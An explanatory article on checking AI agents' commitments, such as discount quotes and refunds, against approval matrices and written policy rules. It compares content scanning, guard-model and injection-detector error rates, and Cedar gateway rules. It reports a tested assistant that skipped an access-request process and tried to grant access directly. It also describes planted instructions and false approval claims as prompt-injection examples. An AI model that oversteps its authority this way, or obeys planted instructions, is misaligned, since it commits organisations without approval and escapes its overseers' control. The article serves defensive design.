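# Checking AI-assisted decisions against delegated authority and policy rules

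## What does it mean for an AI-assisted decision to be within authority?

Delegated authority is the power an organisation gives a role, person or system to make commitments on its behalf, within stated limits. A shop supervisor may refund up to a certain sum, a loan officer may lend under certain conditions, and a salesperson may discount the list price by up to a certain percentage. Decisions beyond these limits go to someone more senior. Organisations now let AI systems propose such decisions to a person or carry them out themselves, and both kinds are AI-assisted decisions. An AI-assisted decision is within authority if the person or system making it has enough delegated authority for that commitment and the decision breaks none of the organisation's policy rules. An authority check tests both conditions.

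Content scanning is a separate family of controls that inspects a model's inputs and outputs at runtime, such as prompts, retrieved documents and answers. It looks for leaked data, unsafe material and prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a model's input to make it follow instructions its operator never authorised. Content scanning and authority checks cannot replace each other. The way organisations handle authority among people helps explain why.

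### The approval matrix

Most sizable companies have a delegation policy. EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* reports that nearly 90% of the more than 200 governance professionals in a survey said they had one. Morrison's *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance* (2025) splits that figure into 79% with a formal or written policy and 11% with an informal one. All respondents belong to the Society for Corporate Governance, which ran the survey with EY, so companies with nobody in charge of governance are probably missing. Even in this group, only 40% held regular training on policy changes, and respondents listed tracking and enforcing the policy among their main difficulties.

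Most of them (54%) prefer a memo plus a matrix, which is a table with kinds of commitment down the side, roles across the top, and a mark where a role may approve. Emory University's matrix for its Campus Life division has separate rows for purchase requisitions under $1,500, under $100,000 and over $100,000. Each figure is an authority threshold, the value or condition above which a decision needs someone with more authority. Where a row has several marks, all the marked positions must approve.

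Authority to approve a decision can depend on more than its value. Florida Tech's *Approval Matrix* (2020) also sorts contracts by length and by whose form they use. A one-year contract needs a contract review if it is on the supplier's own form, but not if it is on the university's approved form. The matrix also allows only the chief financial officer to open a bank account. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public register of what AI agents may do, which would limit agents in the same ways, for example to one class of asset, to obligations of up to $10,000, to one market, or to a period ending on a certain date.

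A check that only compares an amount with the limit in a cell of such a table can miss most of the conditions on using that authority. Under the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Control of Financial Signing Authorities* (2023), authority is assigned to positions, by title. The person in the position cannot delegate it to a subordinate and, with very few exceptions, cannot use it without a valid form in their own name, which they can get only after completing training. The dollar limits include tax unless a note states otherwise. The superior who certifies the form can restrict the authority further, for example by type of transaction or by place. A stand-in may use the authority only while the usual holder is away, and nobody may use it on a transaction from which they could personally benefit.

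Escalation means passing a decision to a person or process with the authority to make it. For example, Royal Roads University (2023) has the usual rule that a single transaction above the budget holder's limit needs approval from a more senior employee with sufficient authority for that amount.

Organisations also separate proposing, approving and committing, even below the limits. At the Canadian department, the person who enters into a contract may not certify the resulting bill, and the person who certifies the bill may not authorise the payment. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that authority to approve a purchase is different from authority to make it. Only procurement staff with delegated authority may commit the laboratory's funds, and they do so when they send out the purchase order, after everyone else has approved. Approval and commitment can therefore happen hours or days apart, with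 different people answerable for each.

### Discounts and price floors

Delegated authority is easiest to measure in pricing. For *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016) surveyed sales managers at 261 makers of industrial equipment. Salespeople at such firms can typically offer discounts up to a set percentage off the list price, say 10%, and must ask a manager for anything larger. The paper's model also explains why a firm would want a price floor.

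Suppose a machine costs *c* to make, and a customer's valuation of it is equally likely to be anywhere between *L* and *H*, with *L* below half of *H*. The chance of a sale at price *p* is then (*H* − *p*)/(*H* − *L*). A salesperson who cannot discover the valuation and earns a share of revenue maximises *p* times this chance, which gives a price of *H*/2. The firm wants profit, so it maximises (*p* − *c*) times the same chance, which gives (*H* + *c*)/2. The salesperson's price is too low by *c*/2 because commission on revenue ignores cost. If *H* is $20,000 and *c* is $8,000, the salesperson quotes $10,000, but the firm would want $14,000. A floor of $14,000 would be right if salespeople never learned anything about their customers, but the more they learn, the lower the firm can safely set it.

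The survey data fit this reasonably well. Managers gave more discount authority to salespeople with longer tenure, more skill and higher commission rates, and less where demand or technology changed quickly. The data are about twenty years old and come from a single sector, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. An AI system earns no commission, so the conflict over cost need not arise unless an operator sets the system up to win as many orders as possible. The argument about knowledge still applies, so the system's discretion should depend on what information it has about the particular customer that head office lacks.

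Tight limits also have drawbacks. In *Effectiveness of Price Delegation*, Gangadhar distinguishes negotiating a price, which a salesperson can do while a supervisor keeps the final word, from having final authority within a range. He compared two Indian vehicle dealerships over five years. At one, salespeople needed a manager's approval for every discount throughout. At the other, from the third year, they could give discounts without approval, up to the commission they had earned that month on add-on products. Sales and gross profit rose at the second dealership, but the commission was also new and the study covered only two dealerships, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the authority alone. The discount limit is a running total, so nobody can apply it by looking at one sale.

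### A quote for $17,000

A hypothetical company sells an item with a list price of $20,000 and uses an AI quoting assistant. Its discount limits resemble an example in the documentation of Conga, a quoting software vendor, in which regional sales managers approve discounts up to 20% and anything higher goes to the business unit manager.

| Who decides | Largest discount | Lowest price on this item |
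|---|---|---|
| Quoting assistant | 10% | $18,000 |
| Sales manager | 20% | $16,000 |
| Director | 30% | $14,000 |
| Floor for everyone | none stated | $14,000 |

A customer asks for a price of $17,000. That is $3,000 off, or 15%, which is within the manager's authority but outside the assistant's, so the request should go to the manager. The software should not treat the request as forbidden, because the company does permit such a sale. If the customer had asked for $18,500, a discount of 7.5%, the assistant could have agreed alone. A refusal would then have been a false block, meaning the refusal of a permitted decision.

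The director's limit and the floor give the same minimum price only at the current list price. If the company cut the list price to $18,000, a 30% discount would bring the price to $12,600, but the floor would still rule out any sale below $14,000. Escalating a request to sell below the floor would not help, because the matrix gives nobody the authority to approve it.

The result of the check also depends on where the numbers come from. If the assistant took the list price to be $18,800, perhaps from an old brochure, $17,000 would look like a discount of less than 10% and pass. An authority check therefore needs trusted facts, which are values taken from a system of record or an authenticated person and not from the model's own statement. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make a related distinction between information that may influence a decision and a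 source with the standing to authorise it. A line in the customer's email claiming that a director has already agreed to 15% is information, possibly false, and does not authorise the discount.

### Advising, drafting and acting

How much the assistant's own limit matters depends on its part in the sale.

When an AI assistant only advises, the decision must be within the authority of the person who makes it, just as if the advice had come from a colleague. For example, a salesperson might ask what to offer, and the assistant might suggest $17,000, but the salesperson decides. If the salesperson may give a discount of only 10%, that limit still applies, however good the advice is.

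Alternatively, the assistant can prepare the complete quote at $17,000 and leave it for a person to send. A click from a colleague without the authority doesn't count as approval, so the check has to establish that the person who sends the quote is a manager or a director, and that they approved this price for this customer.

In the remaining case, the assistant itself acts as an agent, an AI system that chooses steps and carries them out through software tools. It sends a tool call, a structured request to other software, such as "issue quote, item 12, 17,000 dollars". No person reviews the request before it takes effect, so the assistant's own 10% limit applies. If the company wants that limit to hold regardless of what the model does, it needs a gate, which is software outside the model that checks each tool call and allows or blocks it.

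Buiting's master's thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (2026), is based on a case study at the IT firm CGI. She describes AI's move from advising to acting as a redistribution of action within the organisation. She distinguishes capability (what a system can technically do) and autonomy (how far it works without step-by-step direction) from authority (what the organisation formally permits). At CGI, she found that design choices and local judgement often determined authority without an explicit decision. The same can happen when an assistant has a quoting tool but no written discount limit.

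The same assistant can advise on one decision and act on another. Subbarayalu's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* assigns authority to each kind of action rather than to the agent as a whole, on a scale that includes recommending, executing within pre-approved limits, and preparing an action for a named person to approve. The quoting assistant could issue the $18,500 quote, draft the $17,000 quote for the manager to approve, and only advise on a request for $15,000.

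Subbarayalu, a consultant at PwC, also describes a case where the line between giving information and making a commitment is unclear. An insurer's AI agent with access to product information confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included a rider it did not have. A human reviewer caught the error three weeks later. She does not name the insurer, so the case is only an illustration, but a message can commit an organisation even when no payment or order goes through. A company that classes its assistant as "only answering questions" may overlook this.

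### Four questions about one request

Suppose the assistant sends the tool call for $17,000. This raises four questions, and a yes to one is easy to mistake for a yes to another.

An identity check establishes who is asking. The company can confirm that the call comes from its own quoting assistant, working for a salesperson who has signed in. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that credentials can remain valid after the authority behind them has ended, as when a finance director still signs in normally after the company has amended her delegation. They also hold that registering an agent establishes what it is, not what it may do. Their paper describes a product of their own company, ChainIT, but the point doesn't depend on the product.

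Access concerns whether the assistant may use this tool. The answer is again yes, since the assistant issues quotes all day. Zhou and Zhang stress that an available tool shows only what an agent can invoke. Like much writing on computer security, they use "authority" broadly, to cover both the resources someone may reach and the effects they may produce. Keeping access separate matters for commitments, because the same tool can issue a quote at 5% off or 50% off.

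Vivek Vuppala, who builds such products, describes the gap in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant meant to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. Nobody had attacked the assistant. Vuppala recommends that the application that holds the permission refuse such a call regardless of what prompted it, such as a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning.

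A decision is within authority if whoever makes it is allowed to make that commitment at that value. This quote is outside the assistant's authority because it is at 15% and the assistant may only go to 10%.

A content check tests whether the text is safe. The accompanying message thanks the customer, describes the item and offers it at $17,000. It passes because it leaks no confidential information, contains no planted instructions and would offend nobody.

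Three of the four answers support a quote that the assistant had no right to issue. The reverse can happen just as easily. A $19,000 quote is well within the assistant's limit, but if the assistant pasted the company's confidential cost sheet into the covering message, the message should not pass even though the discount would.

A row in a table of limits and a figure in a price list rule out the $17,000 quote, and neither appears in the message. Content scanning would miss the problem because it tests only the text, so an authority check has to test the commitment against records and rules.

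## What does scanning prompts and outputs catch, and what can it not judge?

Most content scanners capture a piece of text, score it with a detector, and compare the score with a threshold. The scanner then acts on the result, usually by allowing the text, redacting part of it or blocking it.

A scanner can check the user's prompt, a document the assistant retrieves, the result a tool sends back, or the model's own output. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only what passes through the point where it is placed. A scanner on the customer chat therefore doesn't catch an instruction hidden in a PDF that the assistant fetches from a supplier's website. Microsoft's Foundry, a cloud service for running agents, applies guardrails to both tool calls and tool responses.

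The detector may be a pattern matcher, which searches for strings with a known form, or a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples that scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If a text scores 0.83, a threshold of 0.8 would block it and a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. A lower threshold catches more problems but also flags more safe text, as Krantz and Jonker explain in *What are AI guardrails?* (IBM, 2025). The platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request set the threshold and the list of unsafe categories, so a bank could scan its public chatbot more strictly than its internal coding assistant.

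### Three kinds of target

Personal and secret data often follow patterns that software can search for, as phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers do. People's names don't follow such patterns, so scanners add entity recognition, in which a model labels words that refer to people, places or organisations. Presidio, a widely used scanning component, finds sensitive content in the data going to and from tools and redacts it. Redaction works well here because the rest of the message usually remains useful. Commercial secrets are harder to detect, since a cost price of $8,000 looks like any other price unless something nearby labels it as confidential.

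To detect prompt injection, the scanners Rebuff and Vigil compare new text with hand-written patterns and a database of past attacks. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), such rules match surface patterns, so they work when the danger lies in a stable string but not when the same words can be innocent or malicious. Because prompt injection has no fixed form, other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of attacks. LlamaFirewall checks for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules), compares the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and checks for insecure code.

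The usual tool for catching unsafe content is a guard model, a language model trained to label text against a written taxonomy of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, now in its fourth version, labels both prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Google's ShieldGemma checks for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. NVIDIA, Alibaba and OpenAI have also published guard models. The NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers write their own sequence of checks around a model, including checks on what users ask, what the model says and which actions run.

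### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of bad items that a scanner flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Either rate is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse, so readers need both to judge a scanner's accuracy. The tests below cover unsafe content and prompt injection, and their results do not apply to scanners for personal data.

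*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The best-balanced model on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. Models did worse on answers, where the best-balanced one missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged a great deal of safe text, while Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard erred towards letting unsafe text through. On prompts, Llama Guard 4 also scored lower than the older Llama Guard 3 in its 8B version, with 66.5 against 73.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

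The test was difficult because many of the unsafe prompts came with an attack strategy. Three large language models set most of the "correct" labels by majority vote, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Only three families of guard model gave explanations, and the passages they cited overlapped very little with the annotators' evidence, scoring below 15 out of 100. Reviewers would therefore have to work out much of the reason for an alert on their own.

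On ordinary prompts, false alarms can be much rarer. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for the injection detector PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. The paper presents a competing tool, with a rate of 1.6%, so there was no obvious incentive to understate the other tools' rates. Still, Llama Guard 4's very low rate fits the *TRACE* finding that this model misses far more than it over-flags.

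For prompt injection, the most useful independent test fixes the false-alarm rate and then measures the share of attacks a detector catches. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, did this at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained two classifiers on public collections of harmful prompts and injections, then tested them on held-out prompts from the same collections. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifiers caught 55% and 74% of the attacks. On 3,986 prompts from a different benchmark, both caught about 10%.

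The first result is rough because that test set had only 40 harmless prompts, and 1% of 40 is less than one prompt. The training set was also small, with 694 prompts, so a product trained on more data might transfer better. Akinrele and Gowda tested one such product, LLM Guard's injection scanner, without retraining it. On the new benchmark, it detected 33% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, slightly better than their own models. On a set whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" or "system", it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 0.3% at 5%. Customers can use such words in ordinary requests, such as "please ignore my previous order".

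Even these figures may be generous, because Akinrele and Gowda in effect chose the threshold for each test set after seeing its results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates injection detectors on the output of agents' tools, does something similar and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

Larger classifiers may handle suspicious but harmless wording better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), every model with at least 4 billion parameters flagged none of the 125 harmless prompts, including 50 chosen to look like attacks. With so few prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.9%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that a smaller classifier flagged at least 15.5% of the difficult harmless prompts at any threshold that caught at least half the attacks.

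Determined attackers can get past such classifiers. Public benchmarks may also overstate the classifiers' accuracy on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ten guard models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. It suggests that benchmark material may have leaked into training.

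### When attacks are rare

Most messages a company scans are harmless, so even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise more false alerts than true ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, and the scanner detects 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages. It raises 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alerts are real.

In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

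*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This share is the scanner's precision. When *p* is tiny, a better detection rate hardly raises it. Catching all 100 attacks would still leave precision at about 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%, with roughly 100 false alerts instead of 999. The uncertainty in the test of 125 harmless prompts therefore matters, because a false-alarm rate of 2.9% would mean nearly 2,900 false alerts. If a scanner caught only 10% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, as Akinrele and Gowda's classifiers did on the new benchmark, about one alert in a hundred would be real and 90 attacks would get through.

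*PIDS-Bench* applies the same formula to two trained injection classifiers. With nine harmless prompts to each attack, 89% of the first classifier's alerts and 81% of the second's flagged real attacks. With 999 harmless prompts to each attack, the ratio in the example above, those figures fell to 7% and 4%.

AUROC, a popular summary measure, hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software designed to recognise, from an agent's recorded steps, that an attacker has taken over the agent. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only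 about one alert in 250 would be real. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, also depended on which harmless runs were used. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% with ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with difficult ones. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attack rate and the kind of harmless material used to calculate it.

A scanner with low precision can still be useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar arithmetic for fraudulent calls, notes that a callback before a large transfer may be worth many false alarms, while blocking routine calls may not be. It also suggests checking mainly at high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. A company could likewise send an alert to a person when the conversation is about to produce a large quote, and only log the alert when someone has asked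 about opening hours.

### One sentence under four sets of facts

Suppose all these problems went away and a scanner caught every leak, injection and unsafe phrase without a single false alarm. It would still pass "We can offer you $17,000", the quote that was outside the assistant's authority in the earlier example. Under the same discount limits, 10% for the assistant and 20% for a sales manager, that sentence can be permitted or not:

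| Who makes the offer | List price that day | Discount | Within authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting assistant | $20,000 | 15% | No |
| Quoting assistant | $18,600 | 8.6% | Yes |
| Sales manager | $20,000 | 15% | Yes |
| Sales manager | $22,000 | 22.7% | No |

Any test that takes only the sentence as input must give the same answer in all four rows, so it will be wrong in two of them. More training data or a better threshold cannot fix this, because neither supplies the sender's role or the current list price. Scanning the whole conversation helps only partly, because a list price mentioned by the customer or the assistant is not reliable.

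People who sell other controls make a similar point. Parwani, who heads product development for AI security, argues in *From Guardrails to Governance* (2026) that guardrails evaluate language and were not built to validate an operation's parameters or take account of who the user is. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who work for Luminos.AI, warn in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that plausible but wrong financial guidance may contain no banned words. All four have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument from the table doesn't depend on their judgement.

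Scanning is still needed when discount limits are well set. An authority check covers only whether the price is permitted, so it would miss an insult in the surrounding text or a leak like the cost sheet pasted into the message for the $19,000 quote. A scanner may catch both, and it can also act earlier. If a planted instruction in a retrieved document told the assistant to give every customer the full 10% discount, the authority check would pass every quote because each would be within the limit. A scanner that flagged the document might prevent the loss.

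### Giving the scanner the company's own rules

Llama Guard's developers wrote its taxonomy of harms, but a company could supply its own rules instead, such as "the assistant may not offer more than 10% off".

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, set out to build guard models for this purpose. They cite Air Canada, which was held responsible for refunds its chatbot offered by mistake, and note that such harms fall far outside the categories of models like Llama Guard. Their rule collection includes "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, each with a policy of typically about ten rules, and the task is to judge whether the assistant broke any of them.

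Existing guard models did badly, even when given the rules. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an extra category for policy violations, and it reached an F1 of 13.1. Their own DynaGuard-8B, trained on tens of thousands of other policies, reached 73.1, and OpenAI's small general model GPT-4o-mini reached 70.1. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly concludes that placing a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a guard model will adapt its judgement. A model that has learned a fixed list of harms may keep applying it.

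Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, repeated the DynaBench test with newer models. Of the 267 conversations that broke a rule, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught five and the other caught six. GPT-5.2, a general model that is no longer OpenAI's newest, caught about 75% and wrongly flagged 9% of the conversations that complied. On AdaptiveSafety, which Feng and colleagues built from records of agents' actions, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations but wrongly flagged about 42% of compliant cases. Their own 8B model caught fewer violations on that test, 82%, but wrongly flagged only about 3% of compliant cases. However, its training examples came from the same process as the test, and on DynaBench it wrongly flagged 21%.

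The reply is therefore partly right, because a scanner can apply a company's rules if it is trained for the task or is a capable general model. Both tests contain many deliberately difficult cases, so error rates on everyday messages may be lower. Even so, a guard that misses a quarter of violations enforces a spending limit poorly, and a 9% false-flag rate would produce 9,000 false alerts for every 100,000 compliant messages.

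Feng and colleagues define a violation as something that the recorded interaction supports, so their guard can use only what that interaction contains, and a better model would not change this. A guard model can judge "Do not discuss religion", another rule in the DynaGuard collection, from the conversation alone because the rule is about wording. The 60-day rule on returns also needs the order date. Even "Do not give discounts" can depend on a record outside the conversation, since "We can offer you $17,000" doesn't show that the price is a discount.

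A company's software could supply the missing facts by giving the guard the list price from the price system and the sender's limit from the authority matrix along with the message. That would turn the scan into an authority check, with a language model doing the comparison. A model may be a reasonable way to apply a rule about tone or misleading claims, but using one to decide whether 15% is more than 10% adds a risk of error that ordinary software doesn't have.

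## How is an authority limit written so that software can enforce it?

Ordinary software can reliably check that 15% is more than 10%, but someone first has to specify exactly what it should compare. Suppose the approval matrix behind the quoting example includes the rule "The quoting assistant may discount up to 10%". That leaves open what the 10% is a percentage of, whether exactly 10% is allowed, and what should happen above it. A colleague would guess or ask, but someone has to settle these points before software can enforce the limit.

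### From a sentence to a decision table

A decision table records those answers. Each row lists some conditions and the result that follows when all of them hold. This one covers requests from the quoting assistant, with the discount measured from the current list price:

| Price | Discount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below $14,000 | Any | Refuse |
| $14,000 or more | 10% or less | Allow |
| $14,000 or more | More than 10%, up to and including 20% | Send to a sales manager |
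| $14,000 or more | More than 20%, up to and including 30% | Send to a director |
| $14,000 or more | More than 30% | Refuse |

Every possible request should match exactly one row. If a request matches no row, the table has a gap, and if it matches two rows with different results, those rows contradict each other.

The original matrix had no equivalent of the last row. At a list price of $20,000, that row never applies, because a 30% discount brings the price exactly to the $14,000 floor. But if the list price rose to $22,000, a price of $15,000 would be above the floor and 31.8% off, a discount nobody has authority to approve. Such a case is easier to settle while writing the table than while a customer waits.

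### From the table to a rule

In 2023, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Cedar, an open-source policy language for writing rules about which requests a system should allow. AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, has a component called Policy that applies such rules to tool calls. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

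The company sends its agent's tool calls through a gateway. For each call, a policy engine evaluates the rules, and the gateway forwards the call only if the result is "allow". AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that this check happens outside the agent's code, so the rules apply however the agent is built. They do not apply to calls that bypass the gateway. If the agent also had a direct connection to the quoting system, it could issue quotes that the rules forbid.

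A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and it can add a condition. In AgentCore, the principal is the authenticated caller, each tool is an action, and the resource is the gateway. The "Allow" row of the table could become this rule, with the gateway's full address shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"QuoteTool___issue_quote",
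  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"quote-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "quoting-assistant" &&
  context.input.price * 100 >= context.input.listPrice * 90
};
```

The first two lines of the condition check the caller's role, which comes from a signed access token. The last line requires the price to be at least 90% of the list price. It multiplies whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. AWS's *Limitations* states that Cedar has no floating-point numbers and keeps only four decimal places. A price of $17,999 gives a discount of 0.10005, slightly over the limit, but software that cut this to four places would get 0.1000 and allow the discount.

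The first row of the table, the price floor, becomes a rule of the other kind:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"QuoteTool___issue_quote",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"quote-gateway"
) when { context.input.price < 14000 };
```

Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Cedar already denies whatever no rule permits, but AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that a forbid rule still protects the company if someone later writes a permit that is too broad. For example, if the company added a permit for directors to give 30% off and later cut the list price, the forbid rule would still block any quote below the floor.

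With a list price of $20,000, the two rules treat the quotes at $18,500 and $17,000 as follows:

| Step | Quote at $18,500 | Quote at $17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller, tool and gateway match the permit | Yes | Yes |
| Price × 100 | 1,850,000 | 1,700,000 |
| List price × 90 | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Permit applies | Yes | No |
| Forbid applies | No | No |
| Result | Allow | Deny, because no permit applies |

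Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so some of the table's detail is lost. It returns "deny" for both a $17,000 quote that a manager could approve and a $13,000 quote that nobody could approve. The software that receives the refusal has to work out whether anyone else may make the decision.

### Exactly at the limit

A quote at exactly $18,000 passes because the rule uses "greater than or equal to". This boundary is easy to get wrong. In April 2026, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gave the refund limit as "$500 or less", but the rule below it permitted only amounts under 500. The gate would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500 that is within authority, which is a false block. AWS's page on writing policies in natural language correctly describes nearly the same rule as "less than $500".

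The consultancy Xebia makes a similar slip in an example about expense claims. The description of one tool covers expenses "up to $50" and that of the next covers $50 to $200, so a $50 claim fits both. The first tool's rule, however, permits only amounts below $50.

Organisations set limits at round numbers, and people often ask for round sums, so requests exactly at a limit are probably more common than chance would suggest. A simple precaution is to test each rule with amounts just below, at and just above its limit, which for the refund rule would be $499.99, $500 and $500.01.

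Testing amounts with cents also checks the number format. AWS's *Schema constraints* says that AgentCore treats a tool's integer inputs as whole numbers and other numeric inputs as decimals, and Cedar compares decimals differently. The blogger chaosreload shows a rule for refunds under $1,000 that AWS's service generated from an English sentence. It uses `lessThan(decimal("1000.0"))` where the AWS example has a plain `<`. The rule and the tool may also use different units. If a refund tool reports amounts in cents, a rule that permits amounts below 500 permits only refunds below $5.

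### Trusted facts

A more serious weakness than the boundary is that the quoting rule takes the list price from the tool call, which the model writes. If the model put the old brochure's list price of $18,800 in the call, the gate would compare 1,700,000 with 1,692,000 and allow the $17,000 quote.

The model also supplies the quoted price, but that number can't be wrong, because the tool issues the quote at whatever price the call contains. The list price is a fact about the company's records, and writing a different number in the call doesn't change it. A rule therefore needs a trusted source for any input that describes an existing fact rather than determining what the tool will do.

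Some published rules depend on inputs that could be wrong. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* has a rule that permits a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. AWS notes that the customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model. The rule works if the tool places the order for that quantity. If the tool only applies a discount to an existing order, the model could enter 50 for an order of five. Another rule in the article blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the date is also an input to the call, so a wrong date could allow a late refund.

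*Policy Schema*, the documentation of a small open project for delegating permissions to agents, describes a spending cap with the same problem. The software checks the cap against an estimated cost given in the call's own arguments. Unlike Cedar, it also treats a missing limit as no limit, so if someone forgets to set the cap, the cost of a call is unrestricted.

AgentCore rules cannot look up a list price, so a trusted price has to reach them another way. They can read the inputs to the tool call and the caller's identity. If the caller signs in through OAuth, a common standard for issuing access tokens, they can also read details from the token, such as a role. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, they can also read the current time, content scanner scores and earlier events in the session.

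One route is a request interceptor, a function the company writes that can change a call before the rules apply to it. According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS article, the interceptor replaces the caller's token with narrower credentials and adds context, Cedar evaluates the altered request, and the tool then receives that same request. For quotes, the interceptor could look up the item in the price system and overwrite the list price the model supplied. It has to overwrite the price every time, because filling in only missing prices would leave wrong ones in place.

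A rule can also use the session's history. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup tool returned within the last hour. A similar rule could require the list price in a quote to equal the price a lookup returned. The rule would also have to match the item number, or the assistant could justify a large discount with the list price of a more expensive product.

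The simplest approach may be to redesign the tool so that it accepts an item number and a discount, then calculates the price from the company's records. The model then never supplies a list price, and the assistant's permit only has to compare the discount with the 10% limit. The calculated price still has to be checked against the floor, which the quoting system could do.

Researchers have also tried to track where a value came from. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets rule writers mark an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, as needing trusted support. The system rejects the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent retrieved. A recipient the user named in the original request is acceptable even if the document names them too. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that this fails if the rule writer marks the wrong source as trusted.

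*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call to a fixed set of facts and applies the rules to them. Ordinary software computes some of the facts, but a language model supplies others, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The decision follows strictly from the facts, so it can still be wrong if the model misreads the text.

### Calls that add up

Even with correct facts, a limit on each call can allow several calls that together exceed it. Suppose the limit is a 10% discount. The assistant takes 10% off a $20,000 price, reducing it to $18,000, and then takes another 8% off, reducing it to $16,560. Each discount is within the limit, but the total discount is 17.2%.

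The mistake is measuring the second discount from $18,000. If the gate checks every quote against the original list price, it compares 1,656,000 with 1,800,000 and rejects the second quote. This check needs no data from the first quote.

Spending limits do need a record of earlier calls, because a single refund doesn't show how much an agent has already paid out. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), also a copy of an AWS article, gives two more cases. In one, a runaway agent keeps trading after its total exposure has passed the risk limit. In the other, an agent approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. Each of these calls would pass if checked on its own.

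A cumulative limit caps the total over a period. The payments company Ripple lets customers set per-transaction, rolling-period and lifetime caps on the same wallet. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar for agents with conditions that can count or add up earlier calls. In AWS's budget example, a rule forbids a transfer if it would bring the total over the last five minutes to $3,000 or more. The gate therefore allows two $1,000 transfers in that period and refuses a third. A company would have to change the comparison to allow a total of exactly $3,000, so a cumulative limit must also specify whether the exact limit is allowed.

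Simultaneous calls cause a further problem. Suppose a company has a daily refund budget of $1,000 and has spent $900. Two customers each ask for $80 at the same moment. Each check reads $900, adds $80, gets $980 and allows the refund. The company has now refunded $1,060, although either refund alone would have been within the budget.

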